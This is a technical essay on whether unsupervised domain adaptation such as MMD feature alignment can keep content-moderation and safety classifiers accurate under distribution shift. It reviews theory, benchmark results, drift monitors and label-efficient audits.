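Under label shift, no useful features can match both the whole datasets and the separate classes without weights. Once each class matches, the distance between the whole datasets is |p − q| times the distance between the classes, as with joint distribution adaptation, where p and q are the shares of harmful texts in the two datasets. Because p and q differ under label shift, this distance is zero only if harmful and harmless texts have identical features, which would make the classifier useless.

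Luo and Ren prove this for any number of classes, provided that the classes' feature distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. This condition matters for classifiers with several categories of harm. If the features in category C were an even mixture of those in A and B, traffic could move from C equally to A and B without changing the overall feature distribution.

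### The same image under a different policy

A policy change can alter many labels while leaving MMD at zero. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) labels the same 62 pairs of images under five policies in its test set, *SafeEditBench*. The share of images labelled unsafe ranges from none under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a couple embracing.

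A classifier that doesn't take the policy as input gives each image the same answer under all five policies. Its error rates under the most permissive and the strictest policy therefore add up to at least 59 percentage points, by the same argument as for aligned features.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a larger test of this kind, PolicyShiftBench. It has 265 images and 28 policies, each combining a risk category with a setting. For instance, a policy for medical education may allow nudity that a policy for family products blocks. Three models described what each image contained, and fixed rules converted the majority description into a label under each policy. 262 of the images appear with both labels, "pass" under at least one policy and "block" under at least one other.

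The Policy Shift Score uses pairs in which the same image should pass under one policy and not under another. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A classifier that ignores the policy scores 0, and independent coin flips would score 25 on average. The table compares this score with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 |
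| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The top three models in the table are specialised safety classifiers. They received the policy along with each image, yet scored far below chance on the pairs because they usually gave both members of a pair the same answer. Their F1 scores don't reflect this failure, because about half of the correct answers are "block". A model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of 0.

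Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs in which one policy permits an image and another blocks it. The 7B model scored 70.4 on policies not in its training data. Removing the part of the loss that compares the two members of a pair lowered its average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. This training requires written policies and labels that follow from them, and live traffic provides neither. The benchmark contains only images.

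An operator normally knows when its own policy changes, and can relabel the training data or give the classifier the new policy. But it isn't told when a word acquires a harmful meaning.

### Information that the features lose

Covariate shift can hold for the texts and still fail for the features. If several texts have the same features z, the probability that a text with those features is harmful is an average over all of them:

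P(1 | z) = average of P(1 | x) over the training texts x with features z

Live traffic may contain the same texts in different proportions, which changes the average even if every text keeps its label.

Suppose the network gives threats and violent jokes the same features, and that the two together make up 10% of each dataset. Threats are 80% of this group in the training data but only 5% in live traffic. A classifier that flags the whole group is wrong about 20% of it in training and 95% in live traffic. MMD does not detect the difference, because the group has the same size and features in both datasets.

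Johansson and colleagues call the extra error the "excess target information loss". It is the live error minus the error the classifier would have on live traffic if each set of features kept its label probabilities from training. Here it is 75% of the group, or 7.5% of all traffic. It is the only term in their bound on the live error that an operator cannot observe without live labels.

The loss is zero if the features are invertible, meaning that each text could be recovered from them. But invertible features preserve every difference between the datasets, so they cannot make separate datasets overlap. Aligning such datasets therefore requires discarding information, and without live labels we can't check whether the classifier needs that information for live traffic. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising features from which the network cannot reconstruct the input, which should reduce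 the loss without eliminating it.

### The impossibility theorems

The examples so far concern particular features or kinds of shift, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves limits for every method that has no live labels. It considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance between the unlabelled datasets, and a small λ. Covariate shift together with only one of the other two is not enough to guarantee that adaptation works.

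As Redko and colleagues state the theorems, there are datasets on which, for any method and any sample sizes, some labelling rule makes the method err on at least half of live traffic with probability at least one half. The two assumptions other than covariate shift are enough together, as the upper bounds on live error show, so adding covariate shift is not essential.

In one of their examples, the training and live datasets interleave. The training texts, all harmless, are at positions 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 1. The live texts, all harmful, are at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. The available classifiers flag everything below some threshold. Covariate shift holds because no position occurs in both datasets, and the distance between the datasets is only about 0.01. A Gaussian MMD would also be close to zero if its bandwidth were much wider than the gaps. Each dataset is easy to classify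 alone, but for every threshold, the error rates on the two datasets add up to at least about 0.99.

Real labels don't alternate this regularly, but the example shows how much a small distance leaves open.

Reweighting can also fail. Ben David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same labelled data and the same unlabelled traffic, where reweighting greatly improves the classifier on one task and ruins it on the other. The survey by Redko and colleagues gives the details. In a version with simple numbers, the training texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are harmful except those between 0.85 and 0.95. The live texts all lie between 0.95 and 1. As before, the classifier flags everything below a threshold.

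Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.85, which misses only the 5% of training texts above 0.95 and passes all live traffic. Reweighting gives those 5% the most weight, so the threshold moves to 1 and the classifier flags all live traffic. This reduces the live error from 100% to zero if the live texts are harmful, but raises it from zero to 100% if concept shift has made them harmless. The survey labels the live texts in the second task as harmful, but its error rates are correct only if those texts are harmless.

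Under stronger assumptions, more data can help, but the amount needed may be impractical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) study a seemingly easy problem. The only classifiers are one that flags every text and one that flags none, and one of them makes no errors on live traffic. Covariate shift holds, and every text is at least half as common in the training data as in live traffic.

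The difficulty is easiest to see if half of all possible texts are harmful and live traffic contains only harmful texts or only harmless ones. With no pattern connecting different texts, a method learns which case it faces only when a live text also appears among the labelled examples. According to the theorem, the total number of training and live texts must be at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

where N is the number of possible texts, ε the error that the operator will accept and δ the accepted chance of failure. With ε and δ both at 10% and a trillion possible texts, this is about 775,000. A single labelled live text would be enough to choose the right classifier.

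Real texts do have patterns, and similar texts often have the same label. Ben-David and Urner therefore prove another limit for labelling rules that change by at most L times the distance between two texts. With d features, each between 0 and 1, the required total is at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × (L + 1)^d)

For L = 2 and the same 10% tolerances, that is about 33 million texts with 32 features and more than a quadrillion with 64. These are worst cases, and a real dataset may need far fewer. Ben-David and Urner also identify settings where most of the large sample can be unlabelled live texts, and the labelled set doesn't need to be larger than in ordinary learning.

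## What happened when alignment was tried on moderation and other text?

OpenAI ran the most direct test in 2022, while building its moderation model. Markov and colleagues had plenty of labelled text from public sources, but classifiers trained on it did poorly on production traffic, and at the start no production text had labels. They therefore trained some versions of the classifier to give public and production texts similar features, and compared them with versions trained normally.

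### OpenAI's experiment

The smallest training set held about 90,000 public examples, drawn from academic datasets and from web pages labelled by OpenAI's annotators. A larger set added 69,000 synthetic examples, written to correct known weaknesses, and the largest also included 60,000 labelled production texts. Training for the aligned versions used another 100,000 unlabelled production texts. Markov and colleagues trained every version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

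These experiments used adversarial alignment with an approximate Wasserstein distance, not MMD. The results may not carry over to MMD, because OpenAI's method trains a small network to find the largest gap between the two datasets' averages, while the gap MMD measures depends on its kernel.

The measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Lowering the classifier's threshold step by step gives a precision at each level of recall, and AUPRC is roughly the average of these precisions. If a test set has two harmful texts and the classifier ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first harmful text and 2/4 at the second, so the AUPRC is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the fraction of test texts that are harmful.

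These are the scores on production texts, with the average over categories added:

| Category | Public data | Aligned | Public and synthetic | Aligned | With production labels | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | .698 | .730 | .726 | .745 | .943 | .939 |
| Hate | .417 | .491 | .551 | .476 | .843 | .818 |
| Violence | .490 | .529 | .532 | .531 | .640 | .633 |
| Harassment | .258 | .369 | .326 | .356 | .453 | .482 |
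| Self-harm | .063 | .281 | .086 | .296 | .621 | .632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .592 | .759 | .779 | .777 | .911 | .936 |
| Threatening hate | .393 | .643 | .570 | .577 | .851 | .854 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .453 | .093 | .507 | .443 | .533 |
| Average | .385 | .532 | .458 | .533 | .713 | .728 |

With only public data, alignment helped in every category. The self-harm score rose from .063 to .281, which is roughly like going from 15 false alarms per hit to between two and three.

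Production labels helped much more than alignment. For a classifier trained on public and synthetic data, alignment raised the average from .458 to .533, while adding the labelled production texts raised it to .713. Once the classifier had those labels, alignment added little except on graphic violence, which gained .090. Self-harm rose from .621 to .632, and hate fell from .843 to .818. Markov and colleagues suspect that alignment hurt some categories because the model found no representation that worked very well for both public and production text.

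Synthetic examples raised the average score by .073 without alignment and by almost nothing with it, so the two methods may have corrected some of the same weaknesses. They also interfered with each other on hate, where synthetic data alone raised the score to .551 and adding alignment lowered it to .476.

The small differences in the table may be due to chance. The table doesn't show how much results varied across the three seeds, and the validation set held only about 5,500 texts. If OpenAI drew those texts at random, only a few would involve self-harm.

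AUPRC also depends only on how the classifier ranks texts. If alignment pushed all the scores up, as it might when the training data contains more harm than the traffic, AUPRC would stay the same while false alarms at a fixed threshold increased. This risk was probably limited because the alignment was weak. The loss multiplied the alignment term by 0.01, and training kept every weight of the comparison network between −0.01 and 0.01. The features therefore probably stayed far from a complete match. A complete match would have forced errors if the share of harmful text differed between the training data and the traffic.

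### Spending the effort on labels instead

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues measured how much a few thousand well-chosen labels could improve a classifier. They began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, people labelled about 2,000 of them, and the team retrained the classifier on the enlarged set. One run chose the texts by active learning and the other at random.

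Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling, depending on the category. About 40% of the texts it selected fell into at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The difference matters most for the rarest harms. Threatening hate made up 0.03% of the random selections and 0.67% of the active learning selections, so 6,000 labels would yield about two examples with random sampling and 40 with active learning. After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning had improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples.

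Alignment can still be useful before any labels exist, because a classifier that ranks production text better will choose better texts to label. Markov and colleagues give this as a reason for using unlabelled traffic throughout a project, but they did not test how much an aligned classifier would improve the selection.

### Hate speech from one corpus to another

Academic work on hate speech has mostly moved classifiers between public datasets, which differ in wording, in how the posts were found and in who wrote them. Because hate speech is rare, researchers often collect it by searching for keywords, and a few prolific users can dominate the resulting dataset. Sarwar and Murdock (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, cite an analysis of one widely used Twitter dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.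 A classifier can do well on such data by learning that author's habits.

Sarwar and Murdock generated new training examples instead of aligning features. They trained a tagger to find the words that make labelled posts hateful, then used it to collect such words from the unlabelled target posts. They put these words into sentences from a large collection of negative tweets and labelled the results as hate speech. AUPRC rose by up to 42% on one dataset, and by 8% and 14% on two others.

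A later comparison found no such gain. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, trained on each of three datasets (HatEval, Waseem and Dynamic) and tested on the other two. Nearly all the methods used BERT, a language model from 2018. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the hateful class and that of the harmless class:

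| Method | Average of six pairs | Dynamic to HatEval | Waseem to Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.3 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Further language-model training on target text | 58.1 | 66.2 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial alignment with distillation | 55.2 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Attention network with adversarial training | 54.0 | 59.1 | 45.4 |
| Training on words shared by both datasets | 53.8 | 60.0 | 37.8 |
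| Sarwar and Murdock's generated examples | 55.4 | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| Bose and colleagues' method | 60.8 | 66.7 | 51.5 |

In further language-model training, BERT learns to fill in hidden words in the unlabelled target text before it learns the task from the labelled source. This training doesn't involve comparing the two datasets. On average, all four established adaptation methods did worse than this, and worse than no adaptation. Bose and colleagues say they had already found in a 2021 study that the adaptation methods were weaker than further language-model training. None of the methods used MMD. Bose and colleagues also found that many of the generated sentences made no sense.

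Results varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. Adversarial alignment with distillation scored 6.3 points higher than no adaptation when moving from Waseem to Dynamic, but 12.0 points lower in the opposite direction (48.3 compared with 60.3). Hateful posts make up 27% of Waseem and 54% of Dynamic. That difference is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why alignment helped in one and hurt in the other.

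Bose and colleagues' own method did best because it uses target labels to find and counter a specific cause of error. A classifier may learn that certain words signal hate and then wrongly flag a sentence such as "Genocide is never ok". The method identifies words that lead to mistakes on about 1,000 labelled target posts and penalises the classifier for relying on them. The other methods used the same labelled posts only to choose among trained models, but an operator without live labels could not do even that.

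### Toxic comments in two benchmarks

CivilComments is a public dataset of comments on online articles, labelled for toxicity. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) adds 1.5 million unlabelled comments to the 448,000 labelled ones. The task is to classify comments accurately whichever demographic group they mention, so a classifier's score is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

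The unlabelled comments made no clear difference. Worst-group accuracy was 66.6% without them, 66.9% with pseudo-labels and 65.7% with further language-model training, and repeated runs of the same method varied by about two points. Language-model training had a small advantage on hate speech, but not here. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training data may already have resembled online comments closely enough that further training did not help. True labels for the extra comments raised the score only to 69.4%, so any method had little room to improve.

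They report no alignment results for CivilComments, but they do for Amazon product reviews, where the classifier predicts the star ratings given by new reviewers. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 54.2% without adaptation, 53.3% with each of two alignment methods, and 52.3% with pseudo-labels. One of the alignment methods was adversarial. The other, CORAL, matches the means and covariances of the features, which makes it a close relative of MMD with a polynomial kernel of degree two.

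Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, used CivilComments to study what happens when class shares change. They left the training data alone and resampled the target comments to have different toxic shares, from the original share to a very different one. They also tried correcting each finished classifier's scores for the new toxic share, which they estimated with a variant of Lipton and colleagues' method. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

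| Training method | Uncorrected | Corrected for class share |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| Adversarial alignment | 86.6 | 88.8 |
| Conditional adversarial alignment | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Pseudo-labels | 87.4 | 89.3 |

The correction added about two points with every training method, and alignment gave no further gain. Weighting the classes inside the alignment term, which should remove the conflict between alignment and label shift, brought the two adversarial methods only to 87.0% and 87.2%. In the text experiments, plain adversarial alignment got worse as the class shares moved further apart, and often did worse than no adaptation.

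This is good evidence for correcting scores when the class shares change, with two reservations. First, the training and target comments came from different articles in the same dataset, so the wording within each class probably changed little, and the estimate of the toxic share was likely to be good. Second, when toxic comments become rarer, lowering every score can raise accuracy even though the classifier catches a smaller share of them.

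### MMD on reviews and newsgroup posts

None of these moderation experiments trained a classifier with MMD. The evidence for MMD on text comes from other tasks, mainly judging whether a review is positive.

He et al. (2018) tested it on Amazon reviews of books, electronics, beauty products and music. A small network learned to label reviews as positive, negative or neutral in one product category and then classified reviews in another. They changed only the mix of sentiments in the unlabelled reviews, keeping the labelled training reviews and the test reviews evenly split between the three labels.

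When the unlabelled target reviews were also evenly split, MMD raised average accuracy from 52.1% to 54.8% and helped on all 12 pairs of categories. When He and colleagues drew the unlabelled reviews at random, 74 to 80% of them were positive, average accuracy with MMD was 52.2%, and MMD lowered accuracy on six of the 12 pairs. From books to electronics, for example, accuracy was 47.2% without adaptation, 53.3% with balanced unlabelled reviews and 45.4% with randomly drawn ones. An operator cannot balance live traffic without knowing its labels, and harmful texts are far rarer than negative reviews.

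Alignment was more useful as preparation for self-training than on its own. He and colleagues' full method, which adds self-training to aligning average features, reached 60.2% with balanced unlabelled reviews and 55.9% with the natural mix. Without alignment, both of their self-training techniques did much worse than no adaptation, and one produced nearly random predictions.

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, compared 20 older adaptation methods, several of them based on MMD, on embeddings from language models. They reduced each embedding to 50 dimensions and chose each method's settings without target labels. These are the accuracies, in percent, on posts from online newsgroups and on Amazon reviews:

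| Method | Newsgroup posts | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59 | 70 |
| Kernel mean matching | 70 | 57 |
| Class weights chosen by MMD | 59 | 70 |
| Transfer component analysis | 61 | 61 |
| Shifting and rescaling the embeddings by MMD | 97 | 63 |
| CORAL | 73 | 70 |
| Training on target labels | 100 | 73 |

Shifting and rescaling the training embeddings to minimise MMD nearly solved the newsgroup task but lowered the score on the reviews by seven points. Kernel mean matching also helped on the newsgroups and hurt on the reviews. Lalou and colleagues think methods that move the embeddings did worse on the reviews because of different class shares in that data. The reviews also left less room for improvement, since even a classifier trained on target labels scored only three points higher than one without adaptation.

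CORAL and other simple linear transformations were the safest choice across all the benchmark's datasets, which also include images, tables and brain signals. They helped on the newsgroup posts and did little or no harm on the reviews. Reweighting often made almost no difference on the real datasets. Lalou and colleagues explain that when the source doesn't cover the target, tuning often selects nearly uniform weights. Leong's weights collapsed similarly on safety classifiers. On simulated covariate shift, reweighting had a clear benefit only when the classifier was linear.

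### Frozen language-model embeddings in 2026

The newest of these experiments is also the closest in design to a modern safety classifier. In July 2026, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, trained a small network on frozen embeddings from Qwen models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from FinBERT, a small model trained further on financial text. The network learned to recognise positive and negative sentiment from restaurant and product reviews. Tran and colleagues then tested it on movie reviews and on sentences from financial news. The scores are macro-F1:

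| Embedding model | Movie reviews | With MMD | Financial news | With MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | .878 | .881 | .309 | .442 |
| Qwen 4B | .928 | .908 | .632 | .728 |
| Qwen 8B | .918 | .921 | .421 | .331 |
| FinBERT | .856 | .841 | .902 | .923 |

On movie reviews, which resemble the training reviews, MMD never raised a model's score by more than .003. In Tran and colleagues' reported results, it lowered the 4B model's score by .020, although they write that all the adaptation methods scored within .006 of one another for each model.

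On financial news, MMD raised the scores of FinBERT and the two smaller Qwen models and lowered the score of the largest Qwen model, the 8B. The test set had only 93 sentences, so FinBERT's gain amounts to about two of them. The 8B model's scores are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of up to .118 between runs, so its loss could easily be chance. The other models were each run once. The 93 sentences also served as the unlabelled target data, so the results don't show how the models would do on new financial text.

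MMD raised the 0.6B classifier's score from .309 to .442, which is still below the .49 or so that coin flips would score with 61% of the sentences positive. Calling every sentence negative would score .28, so the unadapted classifier was close to giving a single answer. Combining MMD with adversarial alignment raised the score to .637.

The bandwidth may have limited MMD's performance. Tran and colleagues fixed σ at 1 for features with 1,024 dimensions, which is probably far too narrow unless they first scaled the feature vectors to a similar length.

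Adversarial alignment lowered FinBERT's score from .902 to .796. Tran and colleagues think it forced the network to discard the finance-specific features that made FinBERT useful. A loss that only draws together training texts with the same label, without comparing the datasets, raised the score to .978. Tran and colleagues suggest aligning datasets only when the embedding model has seen little text like the target. The 8B model complicates this advice, because it did badly on financial news and no form of alignment clearly helped it.

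The 8B model scored .944 when Tran and colleagues adapted the network to movie reviews and then to financial news, using MMD, adversarial alignment and the same-label loss. It scored .428 with the same three losses but no movie-review stage, so its embeddings don't explain the low score.

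## How can an operator tell whether the adaptation worked?

The researchers who tried alignment on comments, reviews and financial news had labelled test sets, so they could see when it helped and when it did harm. After training, an operator with unlabelled traffic has only the error on held-out training examples and the remaining MMD, and neither measures the error on live traffic.

A lower MMD confirms only that training reduced one term of its loss. In the earlier example where each text is a number on a line, the right match and the reversed one both gave zero training error and zero MMD. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights could therefore end in different solutions with the same training error and MMD.

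This also makes it hard to choose λ, the weight of the MMD term in the training loss. Suppose a small λ gives a training error of 2% and an MMD of 0.10, while a larger one gives 4% and 0.02. The standard error bound adds B times the MMD to the training error, so the small λ looks better if B is below 0.25 and the larger one if B is above 0.25. Nobody knows B for a real classifier. The bound also includes the lowest combined error of any single classifier, which may differ between the two settings because it depends on the features. Choosing λ by training error alone would usually mean no alignment, while using only the MMD would favour a λ so large that the features collapse.

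Under covariate shift, an operator could estimate the live error by weighting the errors on held-out labelled examples by Q(x)/P(x). But if the weights are all the same, as they were for three of Leong's four safety classifiers, this estimate is the ordinary held-out error.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other label-free scores rely on the classifier's own outputs, on the assumption that it is less certain when it is wrong. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They train a logistic regression on held-out labelled examples to predict whether each classifier decision is correct. The regression uses twelve signals, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two classes. Its average prediction over a dataset is their estimate of the classifier's accuracy on that dataset.

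The test compares this average on live texts with the average on a labelled test set:

t = (live average − test average + m) / √(s²_live / n_live + s²_test / n_test)

Here m is the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, s the standard deviation of the predictions and n the number of texts. The filter returns "suitable" if t exceeds about 1.64 and "inconclusive" otherwise. With averages of 93% and 94%, an m of 3 points, standard deviations of 0.15 and 1,000 texts on each side, t is about 3, so the filter returns "suitable".

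The 5% limit on wrong "suitable" verdicts applies to true accuracy only if the operator knows how far the estimates are off on both datasets. The operator must then replace m with

m′ = m + overestimate on the test set − overestimate on live texts

If the accuracy estimates are 1 point too high on the test set and 6 points too high on live traffic, m falls from 3 to −2, so the estimated live accuracy would have to be at least 2 points higher than the estimated test accuracy. Pouget and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee without these corrections, and suggest labelling a small live sample from time to time to measure the live overestimate. This overestimate can be large because confidence can stay fairly high after a classifier has stopped working, as it did in Sahoo and colleagues' simulated drift.

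On satellite images, the uncorrected filter with m set to zero never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. It was also right in 93% of tests on CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, but those comments all came from the same distribution as the training data, so the tests don't show how the filter handles changes in toxic language.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a safety classifier. The self-harm detector's accuracy rose on chatbot logs even though it missed most of the harmful texts there, so it would have passed a filter that estimated accuracy perfectly. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover label shift or applications where average performance is not the main concern.

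Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, come closer to what an operator needs by estimating errors separately for passed and blocked texts. They train one small linear model for each verdict on the classifier's internal activations, using labelled examples of the operator's policy. They can then estimate the share of passed texts that are unsafe by averaging the estimated errors for those texts. When they used the estimates to overturn likely mistakes, they caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that three classifiers had missed on two datasets.

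The estimates are valid only while these models remain calibrated to current traffic. Even on held-back data from the same datasets, their average calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. At 1% prevalence and 80% recall, only about 0.2% of passed texts are harmful, so that error would be five to seven times the share being estimated. The error might be smaller on traffic with so little harm, but Sandoval and Topcu tested on datasets where harm is common.

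### What drift alarms detect

Leong tested MMD as an alarm on the embeddings of the same four safety classifiers. The monitor compares embeddings of the latest 100 prompts with stored embeddings of harmless prompts, using a bandwidth set by the median rule. It raises an alarm when MMD² exceeds 95% of the values from 1,000 random reshufflings of the stored embeddings. Leong constructed three kinds of shift and tested each ten times per classifier, and the monitor caught all 120 shifts.

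On windows without a shift, the false alarm rate was 3.3% for DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, 0% for ShieldGemma and 10% for Llama Guard 3. Leong used only 30 windows per classifier, so Llama Guard 3's 10% is three alarms, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Even at 3.3%, a service that handles a million prompts a day, or 10,000 windows of 100, would get about 330 false alarms daily.

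The shifts were also easy to detect because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. With 100 texts, sampling noise in MMD is on the order of 0.1, so by the earlier arithmetic for rare harms, a new kind of abuse would need to make up at least a tenth of traffic to be detectable.

Leong's main monitor uses classifier scores instead of embeddings. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent and reference scores. With the DeBERTa classifier, its false alarm rate was 4.3% on uniform harmless traffic and 23.4% on a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong didn't try the MMD alarm on mixed traffic, but it would probably need the same recalibration, since MMD also responds to any difference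 in the texts.

An alarm shows that traffic has changed, but the classifier may still be as accurate as before. One of Leong's test sets hid harmful requests inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 texts with no harmful content. Every stream built from this set still triggered the score-based alarm.

Alignment makes alarms even harder to interpret. If training has reduced MMD on the aligned features, an MMD alarm on those features may not go off even if the classes are matched the wrong way round. An alarm on the original embeddings will keep going off even if the adaptation succeeded, because the texts still differ.

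Monitoring predicted mistakes is more closely tied to errors. Sandoval and Topcu took traffic judged by Llama Guard 3 and gradually added ten kinds of harm that their error models had not seen. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new harm reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams. When they introduced several harms one after another and reset the monitor each time, it raised no alarm for two later harms, one of them fraud. In their system, people label texts only after an alarm, so nobody would have checked the texts from those two.

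### A monitor that needs labels after all

An overall comparison can miss drift in one small category of harm. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks several quantities for a toxicity classifier: the overall distribution of character sequences, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any of these exceeds its threshold, the system updates the classifier on 800 selected examples.

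On later comments from CivilComments, the overall text distance was 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30. The rate of identity attacks, their average severity and the share of missed toxic comments triggered alarms, but all three rely on human annotations. The monitors that used only the texts and the classifier's scores triggered no alarms, so without labels the problem would have gone undetected. The text threshold was probably too high, since even a move to DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, produced a distance of only 0.28. On DynaHate, uncertainty and toxicity scores did trigger alarms without labels.

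The update uses labels too. Most of the 800 examples are toxic comments with low scores or harmless ones with high scores, and finding them requires labels for the whole pool they come from. For DynaHate, the pool held 3,000 examples, half of them reserved for setting the new decision threshold. Xin and colleagues suggest that delayed reviews or weaker signals could replace these labels in live use, but they did not test either option.

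Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on CivilComments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the false positive rate stayed at about 21% on CivilComments, so the classifier got better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. On DynaHate, the false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%, so some of the extra recall came from flagging more text whether or not it was harmful.

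Xin and colleagues also report that their selected examples gave higher recall than 800 random ones with balanced labels, but the comparison is hard to trust because the reported figures are inconsistent. The toxic share of the test set should equal missed toxic comments as a share of all test comments, divided by the miss rate. For CivilComments, this comes to 50% with the selected examples and 33% with the random ones, although both versions should have been tested on the same comments.

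### How many labels does an audit take?

People can measure recall directly by labelling a random sample of live texts and counting how many of the harmful ones the classifier flagged. With k harmful texts in the sample, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / k)

Estimating a recall near 80% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 246 positive examples. At 1% prevalence, finding that many takes about 24,600 random labels. A 10-point margin at the same prevalence takes about 6,100. At 0.04% prevalence, the 5-point margin would take more than 600,000.

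Sampling by score reduces the number. The operator divides traffic into groups by score, labels a random sample from each, and multiplies each group's size by the harmful share of its sample. Recall is then the estimated number of harmful texts in the flagged group divided by the estimated number in all groups. With the best division of labels between groups, the total needed is

(1.96 / margin)² × (Σ a W √(s(1 − s)) / q)²

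where W is a group's share of traffic, s the harmful share within it and q the prevalence. The factor a is 1 − recall for flagged texts and recall for passed ones.

Take a million texts with 10,000 harmful ones, and a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 17,900 texts and misses 2,000 harmful ones. Now treat the 50,000 passed texts with the highest scores as a separate group of near misses:

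| Sampling method | Labels for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| Random | 24,600 |
| Flagged and passed texts separately | 21,300 |
| Near misses separately, containing 75% of the missed harm | 10,300 |
| Near misses separately, containing 95% of the missed harm | 4,500 |

Separating flagged from passed texts hardly helps, because almost all the uncertainty is about the misses. The large savings come when most misses have fairly high scores, which the operator doesn't know in advance. In the last row, about 2,000 of the labels go to the 932,100 lowest-scoring texts. Even if none of those 2,000 is harmful, up to 0.15% of the group, or about 1,400 texts, still could be. If all 1,400 were, recall would be 71% instead of the estimated 81%. A new kind of abuse that the classifier confidently scores as harmless would be in this group.

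The weighting works only if the operator knows each text's chance of selection. Texts chosen by active learning, which found harmful examples efficiently at OpenAI, can improve a classifier but can't be used without adjustment to estimate its recall.

Comparing the classifier before and after adaptation takes far fewer labels, because only the texts on which the two versions disagree need labelling. Suppose that, in a million texts, the adapted version flags 3,000 that the old one passed and passes 2,000 that the old one flagged. People label 200 from each group and find that 30% of the first and 5% of the second are harmful. The adapted version therefore catches about 900 harmful texts that the old one missed and misses about 100 that the old one caught. The net gain is 800, give or take 200, from only 400 labels. False alarms rise by about 200 (2,100 new ones against 1,900 removed). The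 comparison shows whether adaptation helped, but not how many harmful texts both versions miss. It can also guide the choice of λ.

A small audit can lead an operator to accept a bad update. Sandoval and Topcu accept an update to their error models if recall on 300 labelled items is no more than 5 points below its level before the drift, and they apply a similar rule to false alarms. By this test they repaired 79 of 100 simulated drift episodes, using a median of 600 labels, but recall on held-out data improved in only 44 of the 79. The standard error of recall in these checks was 3 to 7 points. With a standard error of 5 points, an update that had lost 8 points of recall would pass the recall check more than a quarter of the time. That precision requires dozens of harmful items among the 300, but a random sample at 1% prevalence would contain about three.

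### Labels from a language model

A language model can label far more traffic than people can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a few tokens: whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps the intermediate results in memory.

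Anthropic compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier, a language model given instructions for judging conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so harm that neither flags doesn't count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

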